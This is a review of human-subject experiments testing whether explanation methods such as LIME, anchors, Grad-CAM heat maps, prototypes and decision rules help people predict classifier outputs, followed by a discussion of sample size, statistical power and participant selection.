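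| BERT | Student's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT | Student's word weights and cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

None of the explanations significantly improved prediction. Someone who is right about 60% of reviews and ignores BERT should agree with it about 58% of the time, and the group without explanations scored 57.1%. These people may have been judging the reviews for themselves, even after seeing hundreds of the model's outputs. People can still form their own opinions on an unfamiliar task, although those opinions are less useful for prediction.

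Editing separated the methods better. The cue words gave the clearest benefit at test, raising the share of flipped reviews by about 19 percentage points over the group without explanations. The student's word weights alone had a smaller effect that was not significant at the usual 5% level. The result for the linear model's weights is borderline, because the extra fall in confidence is reported as significant at that level in the text, but its interval in the regression table just includes zero. LIME didn't help even while its highlights were on the screen, although people paid attention to them. The first word people replaced in a review was among the most highlighted fifth 67% of the time.

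The group with the cue words was the best at changing BERT's output but no better than the others at predicting it. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without learning how all the words in a review combine to produce an output. Inserting a word that BERT associates with genuine reviews may be enough to flip its output. The participants' edits worked on new reviews, so they had learned something true about BERT, though not enough to simulate it.

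### Shared intuition as part of understanding

One could reply that it is legitimate for people to use their own judgement to predict a model. Developers want a film-review classifier to judge reviews as people do, so someone who expects it to label a glowing review "positive" has a true and useful belief about it. People need an explanation mainly where the classifier departs from what they expect. On this view, a test that excludes people's intuition leaves out part of their understanding.

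Yang and colleagues' theory of how people read heat maps supports this reply. In their formula,

P(label | explanation, image) ∝ P(explanation | label, image) × P(label | image)

the last term is what the person would expect without an explanation. The middle term depends on how closely the heat map resembles the one that the person would have drawn to justify that label. To estimate it, Yang and colleagues asked other participants to outline the regions that mattered for each label. In one case people leaned towards "toaster" until the heat map moved them to "quill", which was the classifier's output. Across the images, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's accuracy, and they fitted people's answers better than initial expectations did alone. People seem to use their intuition both to form a first guess and to notice when an explanation is surprising.

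In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that intuition is essential for detecting errors. They imagine an alien who can't read human language and sees the word "basketball" highlighted in articles that a model labels "sports". The alien can learn to predict the model from this, but can't tell when the label is wrong. In their experiment, 242 people saw a model's prediction and its most important feature while judging whether someone earned more than $50,000. They agreed with the model 54% of the time when the features were labelled "age" and "education", and 71% of the time when they were labelled "feature A" and "feature B". Agreement measures how readily people follow a model, not how well they predict it, but the result still suggests that tests on invented or anonymised tasks miss one of the main uses of explanations.

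Shared intuition is useful knowledge, as the reply says, but it would fit almost any competent classifier, so it reveals little about the one under test. People also rely on it where it fails. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid 300 people for accurate predictions of GPT-4o's average choices in economic games. In a prisoner's dilemma, 57% of the participants cooperated. They predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only 10% of the time. People who gave away more of their own money also expected GPT-4o to be more generous, even in a game they had not played. Experience with AI made no clear difference. Newer models may choose differently, but when people project different preferences onto the same model, some of them must be wrong.

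### Evidence that someone understands the model

People who understand a model should change their predictions when the model changes. An experimenter could test this by having the same people study two equally accurate models that make different mistakes, then predict each model's outputs on the same new items. People who give the same predictions for both have shown only that they know the task. González and colleagues' comparison comes close to this design, but different people predicted each model, and the models differed greatly in accuracy.

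It would also help to ask people for two answers to each item: what they think is right and what they think the model will output. When these differ, the person is predicting that the model will disagree with them. In the first example, where person and model agree on 82% of items, someone who made such predictions at random would be right 18% of the time. If they are right much more often than that, they have probably learned something about where the model's answers differ from theirs. These predictions improve their score on a two-way task only if more than half are right, and there need to be enough of them to make luck an unlikely explanation.

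The experimenter should then check that the person can still predict the model's correct outputs, and that the result holds for the mix of inputs the model will receive in use. If a model is 90% accurate, someone who predicts nine out of ten of its errors but also expects errors in half of its correct outputs would predict its outputs less accurately than someone who always expects it to give the right answer.

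## Which explanations have helped people predict models

Few experiments with people meet all these conditions, but several have compared explanation methods by how well people predict a model after seeing the explanations. Most date from 2018 to 2022 and used small classifiers of text, tables or images. Two from 2026 used similarly simple models but controlled the explanations more closely.

### Predicting only when confident

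In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with anchors in an experiment with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. One classifier predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and another predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. Every student used LIME with one classifier and anchors with the other. For each classifier, the students saw ten outputs without explanations, then one explanation, and then a second. At each stage they predicted the outputs for ten new people.

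Students were asked to make a prediction only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The experiment therefore measured both coverage, the share of items for which students made a prediction, and precision, the share of those predictions that were correct. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had already proposed both scores.

| Explanations seen | Income: precision | Income: coverage | Rearrest: precision | Rearrest: coverage |
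| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 63.5% |
| One from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 55.4% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 95.8% | 45.4% |

The students also predicted how a system would answer questions about two photographs. Their precision was 93% and 99% with anchors and 58% and 76% with LIME, but they answered about twice as many questions with LIME. They were also faster with anchors, taking 4 to 14 seconds on average per prediction after one explanation, compared with 9 to 29 seconds with LIME.

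An anchor makes it easy to know when to decline to predict. One anchor for the rearrest data was that someone with no prior convictions, no prison violations and no crime against property would not be arrested again. A student who reads about a man with three prior convictions can see that this rule doesn't apply to him. LIME's scores don't include such conditions, so students applied them more widely and were wrong more often.

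Narrow explanations tend to score higher on precision, so precision means little without coverage. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share of all items that students predicted correctly. For income, this was 61% after one LIME explanation but 43% after one anchor, about the same as with no explanation. If students had guessed at random instead of choosing "I don't know", they would have predicted more income items correctly with one anchor than with one LIME explanation (72% to 66%), but fewer rearrest items (62% to 77%). With two explanations, both results would have been reversed. These estimates are rough, since students might have guessed better than chance, but they suggest that anchors' main advantage was helping students recognise what they didn't know. That is more useful to a doctor who can ask a colleague when unsure than to someone who has to predict every output.

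The students also seem to have used more than the anchors. In a separate calculation, a typical anchor applied to at most 11% of the income records and 7% of the rearrest records. Students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43% of people in the income data and 25% in the rearrest data. Unless their anchors were unusually broad, they must have relied partly on the ten outputs they had seen earlier.

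### Five methods on film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal didn't let people decline to make a prediction. They tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In each test, a student used one explanation method with either film reviews or the income data that Ribeiro and colleagues used. Ten students came back for a second test with a different method and dataset. Hase and Bansal excluded two students who did badly on a screening test and one who finished far too quickly, leaving 2,166 responses from 39 tests.

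The explanations tested were LIME, anchors, prototypes, paths across the decision boundary, and a composite that showed all four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Each response is counted in two columns, one for its dataset (reviews or incomes) and one for its test (forward or counterfactual).

| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
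| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Path across the boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

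Only LIME's gain of 11.25 points on incomes and the prototypes' gain of 9.53 points on counterfactual tests are statistically significant. The experiment was small, so the other results don't show that those methods failed. Anchors, for example, could have raised accuracy on incomes by up to 14 points or lowered it by up to 4.

All five methods have positive estimates on the counterfactual test, but on the forward test only LIME's is much above zero. Memory might explain the difference, because the explanation stayed beside the item in the counterfactual test, while in the forward test students had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input. Practice can't easily explain the difference, because students answered the same questions twice in both tests.

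The composite gave students the most information but did no better overall than single methods. The review of the "bittersweet" film suggests why. The correct prediction was that the classifier would label the review's "teary" version negative. After students saw explanations, 7 of 13 responses were correct, and no method improved on their earlier accuracy.

LIME was the most misleading of the four explanations, because its tiny scores suggested that the label would stay positive. The anchor no longer applied, and neither the path nor the prototype showed whether these particular changes mattered. Even all four together would not show what the positive label depended on.

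On the review that began "Pretty much sucks", correct responses with LIME and prototypes rose from 3 of 6 to 5 of 6. The edit to this review kept the words that both explanations had marked as important, and the label didn't change. It is probably easier to use these explanations to predict that a label will stay the same when the important words are kept than to predict what happens when those words change, though two items are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal draw the related lesson that explanations need to distinguish the features that are sufficient for an output from those that are necessary.

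### Heat maps of photographs

For images, most researchers have tested heat maps (also called saliency maps), which colour the regions that counted for or against a label. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment in which 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's outputs, and half the participants also saw heat maps for those 12. Nobody saw a heat map for the photograph they had to predict, so the maps couldn't give away the answer.

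People who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't, a difference that was only just significant. Showing the network's numerical scores for each label made no significant difference.

Eight of the 14 outputs were errors, and these were hard to predict. Across all groups, people were right about 79% of the correct detections, 47% of the false detections and 37% of the animals that the network missed. They expected the network to be right about two-thirds of the time. The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher figures, 49% for false detections and 44% for misses, which seem to describe the people who saw the maps. If so, people without maps were right about 45% and 30% of the time, and nearly all of the maps' benefit came from helping people predict errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design can't support firm conclusions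 about each type of output, partly because it included no photographs in which the network correctly detected nothing.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features that they thought the network responded to. Among people with maps, 84% of the features listed were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs and outlines. Without maps, the figure was 55%, and people more often mentioned the background and the colours. A heat map can't mark contrast or lighting, so if the network depended on these, the maps may have drawn attention away from them.

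*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* reports experiments with 1,150 online workers on three image classifiers: the one that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, one that sorted leaves into two plant families, and one that told kit foxes from red foxes. About 240 people per classifier passed the screening. They studied five images with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations, and then repeated this twice with other images. During the tests they could look back at the five images they had just studied, so they had less to remember. The paper criticises Hase and Bansal for testing the same students before and after explanations, always in that order, and instead assigns each person to only one condition.

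One group saw no explanations, six groups saw different kinds of heat maps, and a control group saw maps of whatever was eye-catching in the image, which had nothing to do with the classifier. Averaged over the three rounds, their accuracy was:

| Heat maps during training | Wolf or husky | Leaf family | Kit fox or red fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching regions (control) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
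| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |

Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, raised people's accuracy in predicting the snow classifier by 21 points. Occlusion (covering one patch of the image at a time to see what changes) and SmoothGrad (averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image) also gave significant gains on this classifier. On leaves, SmoothGrad, plain gradients and integrated gradients gave significant gains. No method helped with foxes. The control maps make it unlikely that the gains on the snow classifier came from people paying more attention to images with colours on them.

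The researchers suspect that the best method depends on the size of the features a classifier uses. Snow covers much of the background, so a coarse map shows it well, while plain gradients break it into scattered dots. The leaf classifier seemed to rely on veins and edges, which a coarse map blurs.

The researchers explain the fox results differently. They argue that a heat map shows which parts of an image affect the classifier's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If the map highlights a fox's ears, a participant still doesn't know whether the classifier is using their shape, their size or something else. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, and found that maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This fits their explanation, but with only three classifiers, other differences between the tasks could have produced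 the same pattern. For example, the classifier had misclassified half of the images in the fox experiment, and no single rule as obvious as the presence of snow explained those errors.

### Picking out the model's output

A heat map can contain all the information needed to identify a model's output and still not help people identify it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies with 50 people each. In some of them, participants saw a photograph with four heat maps, each for a different hidden label, and had to pick the heat map for the label the network had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

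One of the networks, BagNet, adds up the evidence in each label's heat map and outputs the label with the highest total, so participants only had to find the map with the most red to predict its output. On photographs of birds, they identified 50% of the network's correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones, apparently because the maps for the leading labels looked too much alike. With Grad-CAM, participants identified 69% of the correct outputs and 54% of the wrong ones. On photographs of everyday objects, no group averaged more than 48%.

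Kim and colleagues also tested two networks that compare parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are small patches from training photographs. They asked participants for the correct species, which was also the network's output because they used only photographs that the network had classified correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time with ProtoPNet and 34% with ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Participants had to make only the last two of ProtoTree's decisions, and most had shown in a warm-up that they could follow a simple tree.

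Participants seem to have had trouble judging resemblance. Their ratings of how well a patch matched a ProtoTree prototype had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's scores. A prototype can only help someone predict an output if they can tell which patches the network will score as similar. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the scores these networks use to compare matches, and that it split the prototypes by label, which many of the networks don't do. Showing the scores would have been fairer to the method, but it might have let participants read off the answer without judging the matches.

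In another task, participants saw a single output with its explanation and said whether they thought the output was correct. They accepted many wrong outputs:

| Network or method, on birds | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the output. That may be right, but no group judged outputs without explanations, so we don't know how many people would have accepted anyway. The results do show that people often found explanations of wrong outputs convincing, which could partly explain why Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants expected so few errors. When a map highlights a plausible part of the animal, people have little reason to expect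 that the network will fail to recognize the animal.

### Rules, weights and inaccurate heat maps

People given explanations of single outputs have to work out the general pattern themselves. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested explanations that summarise a whole model. Its two neural networks used six features each to classify wines by quality and mushrooms as edible or inedible. One group of participants saw a decision tree with two or three levels, another saw a list of weights for three or six features, and a third saw one or the other at random on each trial. All 340 participants had passed a comprehension test that another 300 people failed.

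Each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of the test items, so someone who followed it perfectly would score 90%. Participants made 40 predictions and learned the network's output after each. They could see the explanation on only some trials. The others measured what people remembered, so they don't provide a no-explanation baseline.

With the tree in view, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. Without it, they predicted 63.9% for both. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Which explanation worked better therefore depended on both the data and whether people could still see the explanation. On mushrooms, people who could see their explanation did better with the tree than with weights (78.7% to 65.6%), but on wines, people who couldn't see it did better with weights (72.3% to 63.9%). Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the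 mushroom data suited the tree because the mushroom features had less linear effects, and that people can absorb weights more easily than rules. Someone who forgets the exact weight on alcohol can still remember that more alcohol means a better wine, but someone who forgets a threshold in a tree may not know which branch to follow.

Participants then had the harder task of changing one feature to flip the network's output, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim had first proposed. On wines, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree, while on mushrooms there was no significant difference. People who had used the tree made smaller changes, probably because they tried to move a value just past one of its thresholds. The tree only approximates the network, so crossing the tree's threshold may not flip the network's output. An explanation can therefore be accurate enough for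 predicting most outputs and still mislead people about where the output changes.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, examined how accurate a heat map needs to be. They showed 200 graduates wavy lines and said an AI had sorted the lines into two classes. There was no AI. A line belonged to class A if a certain short stretch contained an added peak, and to class B if it contained an added valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made this stretch hard to find without help, so a heat map marked where it was. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the map so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch.

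Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more. The maps stayed in view but couldn't reveal the answer, because people still had to see whether the marked stretch went up or down.

| Share of the map in the right place | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give a score of 50%, so a map that was 30% out of place was nearly useless. The difference between maps that were 100% and 85% correct was inconclusive. Of the 51 people with fully correct maps, 23 scored at least 80%, while many others scored near 50%. Nobody with the two least accurate maps scored above 75%. Baer and colleagues didn't test anyone without a map, so we can't tell whether the inaccurate maps distracted people or just gave them too little information.

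Surprisingly many people failed even though their map was perfect and the AI's rule was simple. Some may have misunderstood the map. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the colours, for example that it "focused on the hot areas". Only 12 of the 23 high scorers with perfect maps could describe the rule, although the others may have known it without being able to put it into words.

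### Patterns and differences between the experiments

The largest gains came when the model followed one simple rule that people didn't expect and the explanation made it visible. Examples include Grad-CAM's 21-point gain on the snow classifier and the highlights that helped people predict González and colleagues' odd question-answering model. Gains were small or absent for film reviews, cats and horses, and foxes, where the models presumably relied on many weaker cues. This is discouraging for using these explanations on realistic models. Even a simple rule didn't guarantee a gain, as Baer and colleagues found.

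The type of data matters too. LIME clearly helped Hase and Bansal's students predict a model's outputs for income records but not for reviews, and Ribeiro and colleagues' students also became more accurate on income records after seeing LIME. A likely reason is that every income record has the same few features. Someone who learns that being married raises the output can use this for the next person, whereas the word "bittersweet" may never appear in another review. The wine and mushroom data also have a fixed set of features, and people predicted the networks trained on them fairly well.

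People generally did better when they could consult the explanation than when they had to remember it. The most direct evidence comes from the trees in Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, and Hase and Bansal's counterfactual results also suggest it. Weights were an exception, because people seemed to remember them. So a method that does badly in a memory test might still be useful to someone who can keep the explanation on screen.

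No kind of explanation was best in every case. Grad-CAM was the best of six methods for wolves and the worst for foxes, and the ranking of rules and weights reversed between mushrooms and wines. Researchers who test a method on one dataset have little basis for recommending it for another.

Some of the apparent disagreements probably come from how the tests were designed. Anchors look excellent in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, which let people skip cases an anchor didn't cover, but unremarkable in Hase and Bansal's, even though both used the income data. Hase and Bansal also balanced correct and incorrect outputs, unlike Ribeiro and colleagues. Prototypes helped in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, where students saw a whole sentence or record, but did little for *HIVE*'s participants, who had to match small patches of bird images. These two results are harder to compare because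 the data, networks and questions all differed, so either could be specific to its setting.

Newer tests don't always use the stricter designs. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted outputs while looking at explanations of those same outputs, on texts that the models mostly classified correctly. Participants could score well because the explanations gave away the outputs or because they classified the texts correctly themselves, so their scores aren't comparable with those from experiments that hid the explanations during prediction and balanced correct and incorrect outputs.

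## Sample size, learning effects and choice of participants

Chance may explain some of these disagreements, because many of the experiments were small. Suppose people predict a film-review classifier correctly 65% of the time, and explanations would raise this to 70%. An experimenter shows explanations to one group and not to another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group must provide

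*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

responses, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Here *n* is about 1,370.

The formula assumes independent responses, as if 1,370 people each answered one question. In practice each person answers dozens, and a careful reader gets most of them right, while someone who is guessing gets about half. A second answer from the same person therefore adds less information than an answer from someone new. If each person answers *m* questions, and *ρ* is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the experimenter needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many responses. With 32 questions and a correlation of 0.05, that is 2.55 times as many, or about 3,500 responses from 110 people in each group.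 Even a correlation this small means that people's underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

| Accuracy with explanations (65% without) | Independent responses per group | People per group, 32 questions each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 67% | 8,800 | 700 |
| 70% | 1,370 | 110 |
| 75% | 326 | 26 |
| 80% | 135 | 11 |

Longer tests don't help much. With 64 questions per person, the experimenter would still need about 90 people per group to detect the 5-point gain. With unlimited questions, the experimenter would need about 70.

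Hase and Bansal had roughly 200 responses for each method on each dataset, from an average of about four student tests. Their students answered the same questions before and after seeing explanations, so the experiment needed fewer responses than one with two separate groups. But the 95% intervals were still ±9 points or wider. With an interval of ±9, the experiment would have an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true gain were at least about 13 points. It would detect a true gain of 5 points only about one time in five.

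Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true gain is 5 points and only estimates above 9 are significant, every significant estimate will be at least 4 points too high. Those estimates will average between 11 and 12 points, more than double the true gain. LIME's significant gain on income records was 11.25 points. That could be accurate, but an experiment of this size would often produce such an estimate when the true effect is much smaller.

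### Answers that depend on each other

Answers to the same question also depend on each other. If an edited review is misleading, most people will get it wrong, so a hundred answers to it provide little evidence about other reviews. When everyone sees the same 32 questions, recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise for those questions only.

A block bootstrap takes both kinds of dependence into account. A program draws people at random from the participants, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original experiment. It does the same with the items, recalculates the gain, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recalculated gains gives the confidence interval. Because the program draws all of a person's answers together, it doesn't treat hundreds of correct answers from a few unusually good participants as independent. Hase and Bansal used this method, but with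 so few students per condition the program had few different people to draw from, so even their wide intervals may be too narrow.

A mixed model handles the problem by estimating an adjustment for each person, and often for each item, alongside the effect of the explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues fitted mixed models because some participants might guess high on every apartment, whichever version of the pricing model they saw. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for credit limits, included adjustments for both participants and questions.

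Experimenters can use the same kind of model to choose a sample size. Card and colleagues recommend simulating thousands of datasets with a plausible gain and plausible differences between people and items, analysing each one, and counting how often the gain is significant. Leaving out the differences between people can make a design look more powerful than it is. Card and colleagues also warn against calculating power after the experiment from the observed effect. A significant result doesn't show that the experiment had high power.

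### Ten comparisons and one small p-value

LIME's gain on income records had a p-value of .014, meaning that if LIME made no difference, a result at least this extreme would occur 1.4% of the time. But Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two datasets. If none of the ten combinations had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13%. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests and doesn't require independence, gives .14. The prototypes' gain on counterfactual tests had a p-value of .032, which becomes .32 after the same correction for ten combinations of method and test type.

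Neither result is significant at the 5% level after correction, but LIME may still have helped. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, students also predicted a model's outputs on income data more accurately after seeing LIME explanations, which makes a real effect more believable than the corrected p-value alone would. If Hase and Bansal had named LIME on income records as their main comparison before collecting data, they could have used the uncorrected p-value of .014.

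"No significant gain" doesn't mean "no gain" when the intervals are as wide as these, though people often read it that way. To show that an explanation doesn't help enough to matter, an experimenter has to choose the smallest useful gain, say 5 points, and get an interval that lies entirely below it.

The same mistake can produce a false ranking. On income records, LIME's gain was significant and the anchors' gain of 5 points wasn't. But the two gains differed by about 6 points, with an interval of roughly ±12 points if we treat the two groups as independent, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer LIME to anchors.

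### Learning from examples

People can also learn to predict a model just by watching it. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) compared this kind of learning with the effect of explanations. The task model answered questions about photographs, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and had some quirks. For example, it would name the dominant colour in the scene when asked about the colour of the grass in a photograph without any grass.

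They recruited 280 online workers and gave each one question paired with 100 photographs, 50 for training and 50 for testing. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others picked the exact answer they expected it to give from a list of 1,000. Some workers learned after each training prediction whether they had been right, but nobody received feedback during the test.

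Feedback raised workers' accuracy at predicting the model's successes and failures from 63% to 76%, and at predicting its exact answers from 21% to 51%. Part of the second gain probably came from workers learning which answers the model tended to give. For "What time is it?", they learned to expect "daytime" instead of a clock time. But always choosing the model's most common answer to the question would have scored only 31%, so they had learned more than that.

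Some groups also saw attention maps of the words and image regions the model weighted most, Grad-CAM heat maps, or bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers without naming the answers. None of these explanations made a significant difference, whether or not workers also had feedback. Most of these groups saw explanations of the same items they had to predict, which should have made the task easier.

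The 280 workers covered at least ten combinations of task, feedback and explanation, so there were at most 28 per combination on average. That was enough to detect the large effect of feedback, but the study could easily have missed a 5-point gain from explanations. The safest conclusion is that 50 examples with feedback helped far more than these explanations did. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they also noticed that the explanations made it easy to imagine patterns that weren't there.

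Learning from examples can inflate the gains in before-and-after tests such as Hase and Bansal's. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) uses the same design, with 244 people in three groups that each saw one type of explanation. The groups can reasonably be compared because they all had the same practice, but the size of each group's improvement is harder to interpret. Restudying examples without feedback on one's predictions probably teaches less than Chandrasekaran and colleagues' training, which included feedback. But the gains of 13 and 30 points from that feedback were larger than any gain Hase and Bansal measured, so even a fraction of that effect would matter.

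*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the researchers who ran the wine and mushroom experiment, separated the effect of explanations from that of practice on examples. In the study, 335 people predicted classifications of wines, incomes or forests from five features. Everyone practised on ten items with feedback in each of two sessions, but one group never saw explanations. The others saw scores for how much each feature mattered, and some also saw which label each feature favoured. People who had practised with explanations generally predicted better than the group without them, even when the explanations were hidden during the test, though which differences were significant varied by dataset. Explanations did add something to examples here, perhaps because five named features are easier to follow than a photograph.

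Even with equal practice, people who see explanations may try harder because they have something extra to read. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) therefore included a group with no explanations and a group with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information. A simulation test could include the same two groups.

### The same people or different people

Testing each person both with and without explanations requires far fewer participants than testing separate groups, because a person's general ability affects both scores and cancels out when they are compared. In the worked example, about 40 people would be enough if each answered 32 questions without explanations and 32 different ones with them, compared with 110 people in each of two groups. This assumes that explanations help everyone equally and that practice has no effect.

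Experimenters normally control for practice by showing half the participants explanations first. But the *CoAX* results suggest that people can't unlearn an explanation, so those participants would no longer provide a clean baseline. If everyone sees explanations second, practice may make the explanations look better and fatigue may make them look worse. Using separate groups avoids these problems but requires more people. Chandrasekaran and colleagues allowed each worker to do only one task for this reason, which made data collection very slow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept people from their earlier experiments out of the later ones.

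Memory affects both designs. Some participants in *CoAX* received signed feature scores. When they could see the scores, all those whose answers fitted a recognisable strategy seemed to add them up. When the scores were hidden, only 32% to 65% still seemed to do so, depending on the dataset, and the rest looked at a few features instead. A test from memory can therefore measure a different way of reasoning from the one people use when they can see the explanation.

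Fatigue is harder to detect. Some of Hase and Bansal's students left before finishing. In *CoAX*, which took about 35 minutes, 14% of participants answered as if at random, but the share was the same in both sessions, so fatigue probably wasn't the cause. Whatever the cause, if 14% of participants guess, a true gain of 5 points shrinks to 4.3, and detecting it takes about 36% more people.

### Who takes part

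In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies of explanations published from 2012 to mid-2022 and found that most tested lay people. Lay people were the only intended users in 69% of the studies, technical experts in about 11%, and experts in the application area, such as doctors and lawyers, in 6%. Of the studies with lay people only, 70% contained no sign that the researchers had checked whether participants had a technical background.

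The choice of participants can change the result. According to *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), a 2021 study by Wang and Yin that included forward simulation found that the effect of explanations depended on people's expertise in the subject. Familiarity with the type of model probably matters too. In an informal trial, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had two researchers predict the photograph model's failures without feedback. One who worked on such models was right 80% of the time, and one from another part of computer vision was right 60%. Two people are too few to establish a difference, but a developer debugging a model is likely to start with knowledge that a crowd worker lacks.

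Hase and Bansal required their student participants to have taken a course in computer science or statistics because the explanations involved conditional probabilities, so a method that helped these students might still confuse a loan applicant. Professionals are hard to recruit in large numbers, so it helps to test each one several times. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) had analysts judge cases with and without explanations, and used a mixed model to adjust for the analysts' experience, case difficulty and repeated exposure.

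Crowd workers are easier to recruit, but *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that they often want to finish quickly for the money. Researchers counter this with screening and pay. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* rejected workers who guessed a model's output within five seconds, too quickly to have read the review. It paid the rest $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each output they flipped. These bonuses reward people for predicting the model instead of just finishing. Stricter screening reduces guessing but narrows the population. In *CoAX*, 165 people, about a third of those who tried, failed the comprehension questions, so its results apply to people who can already read the explanations.

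Participants can now also paste questions into a chatbot, so a simulation test may end up measuring a language model's answers instead of theirs. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected chatbot use in under 10% of survey responses from the recruitment platform Prolific, but in over 80% from Mechanical Turk, which supplied the workers for several of the older simulation experiments. Those groups had only about 50 people each, and the researchers couldn't confirm their suspicions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had better evidence for Prolific, because 408 of its workers who used ChatGPT weekly shared their chat histories. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of these workers' 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. About half of the assisted submissions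 involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which are the formats simulation tests use, but Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text.

### Planning the experiment

Peters and Carman found that 88% of the studies they reviewed gave no reason for their sample size, yet 68% stated conclusions about people or users in general. They want journals to require researchers to justify their sample size, describe participants' relevant background, and state whom the results apply to. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heat maps, found that almost half of the studies did not report statistical analyses.

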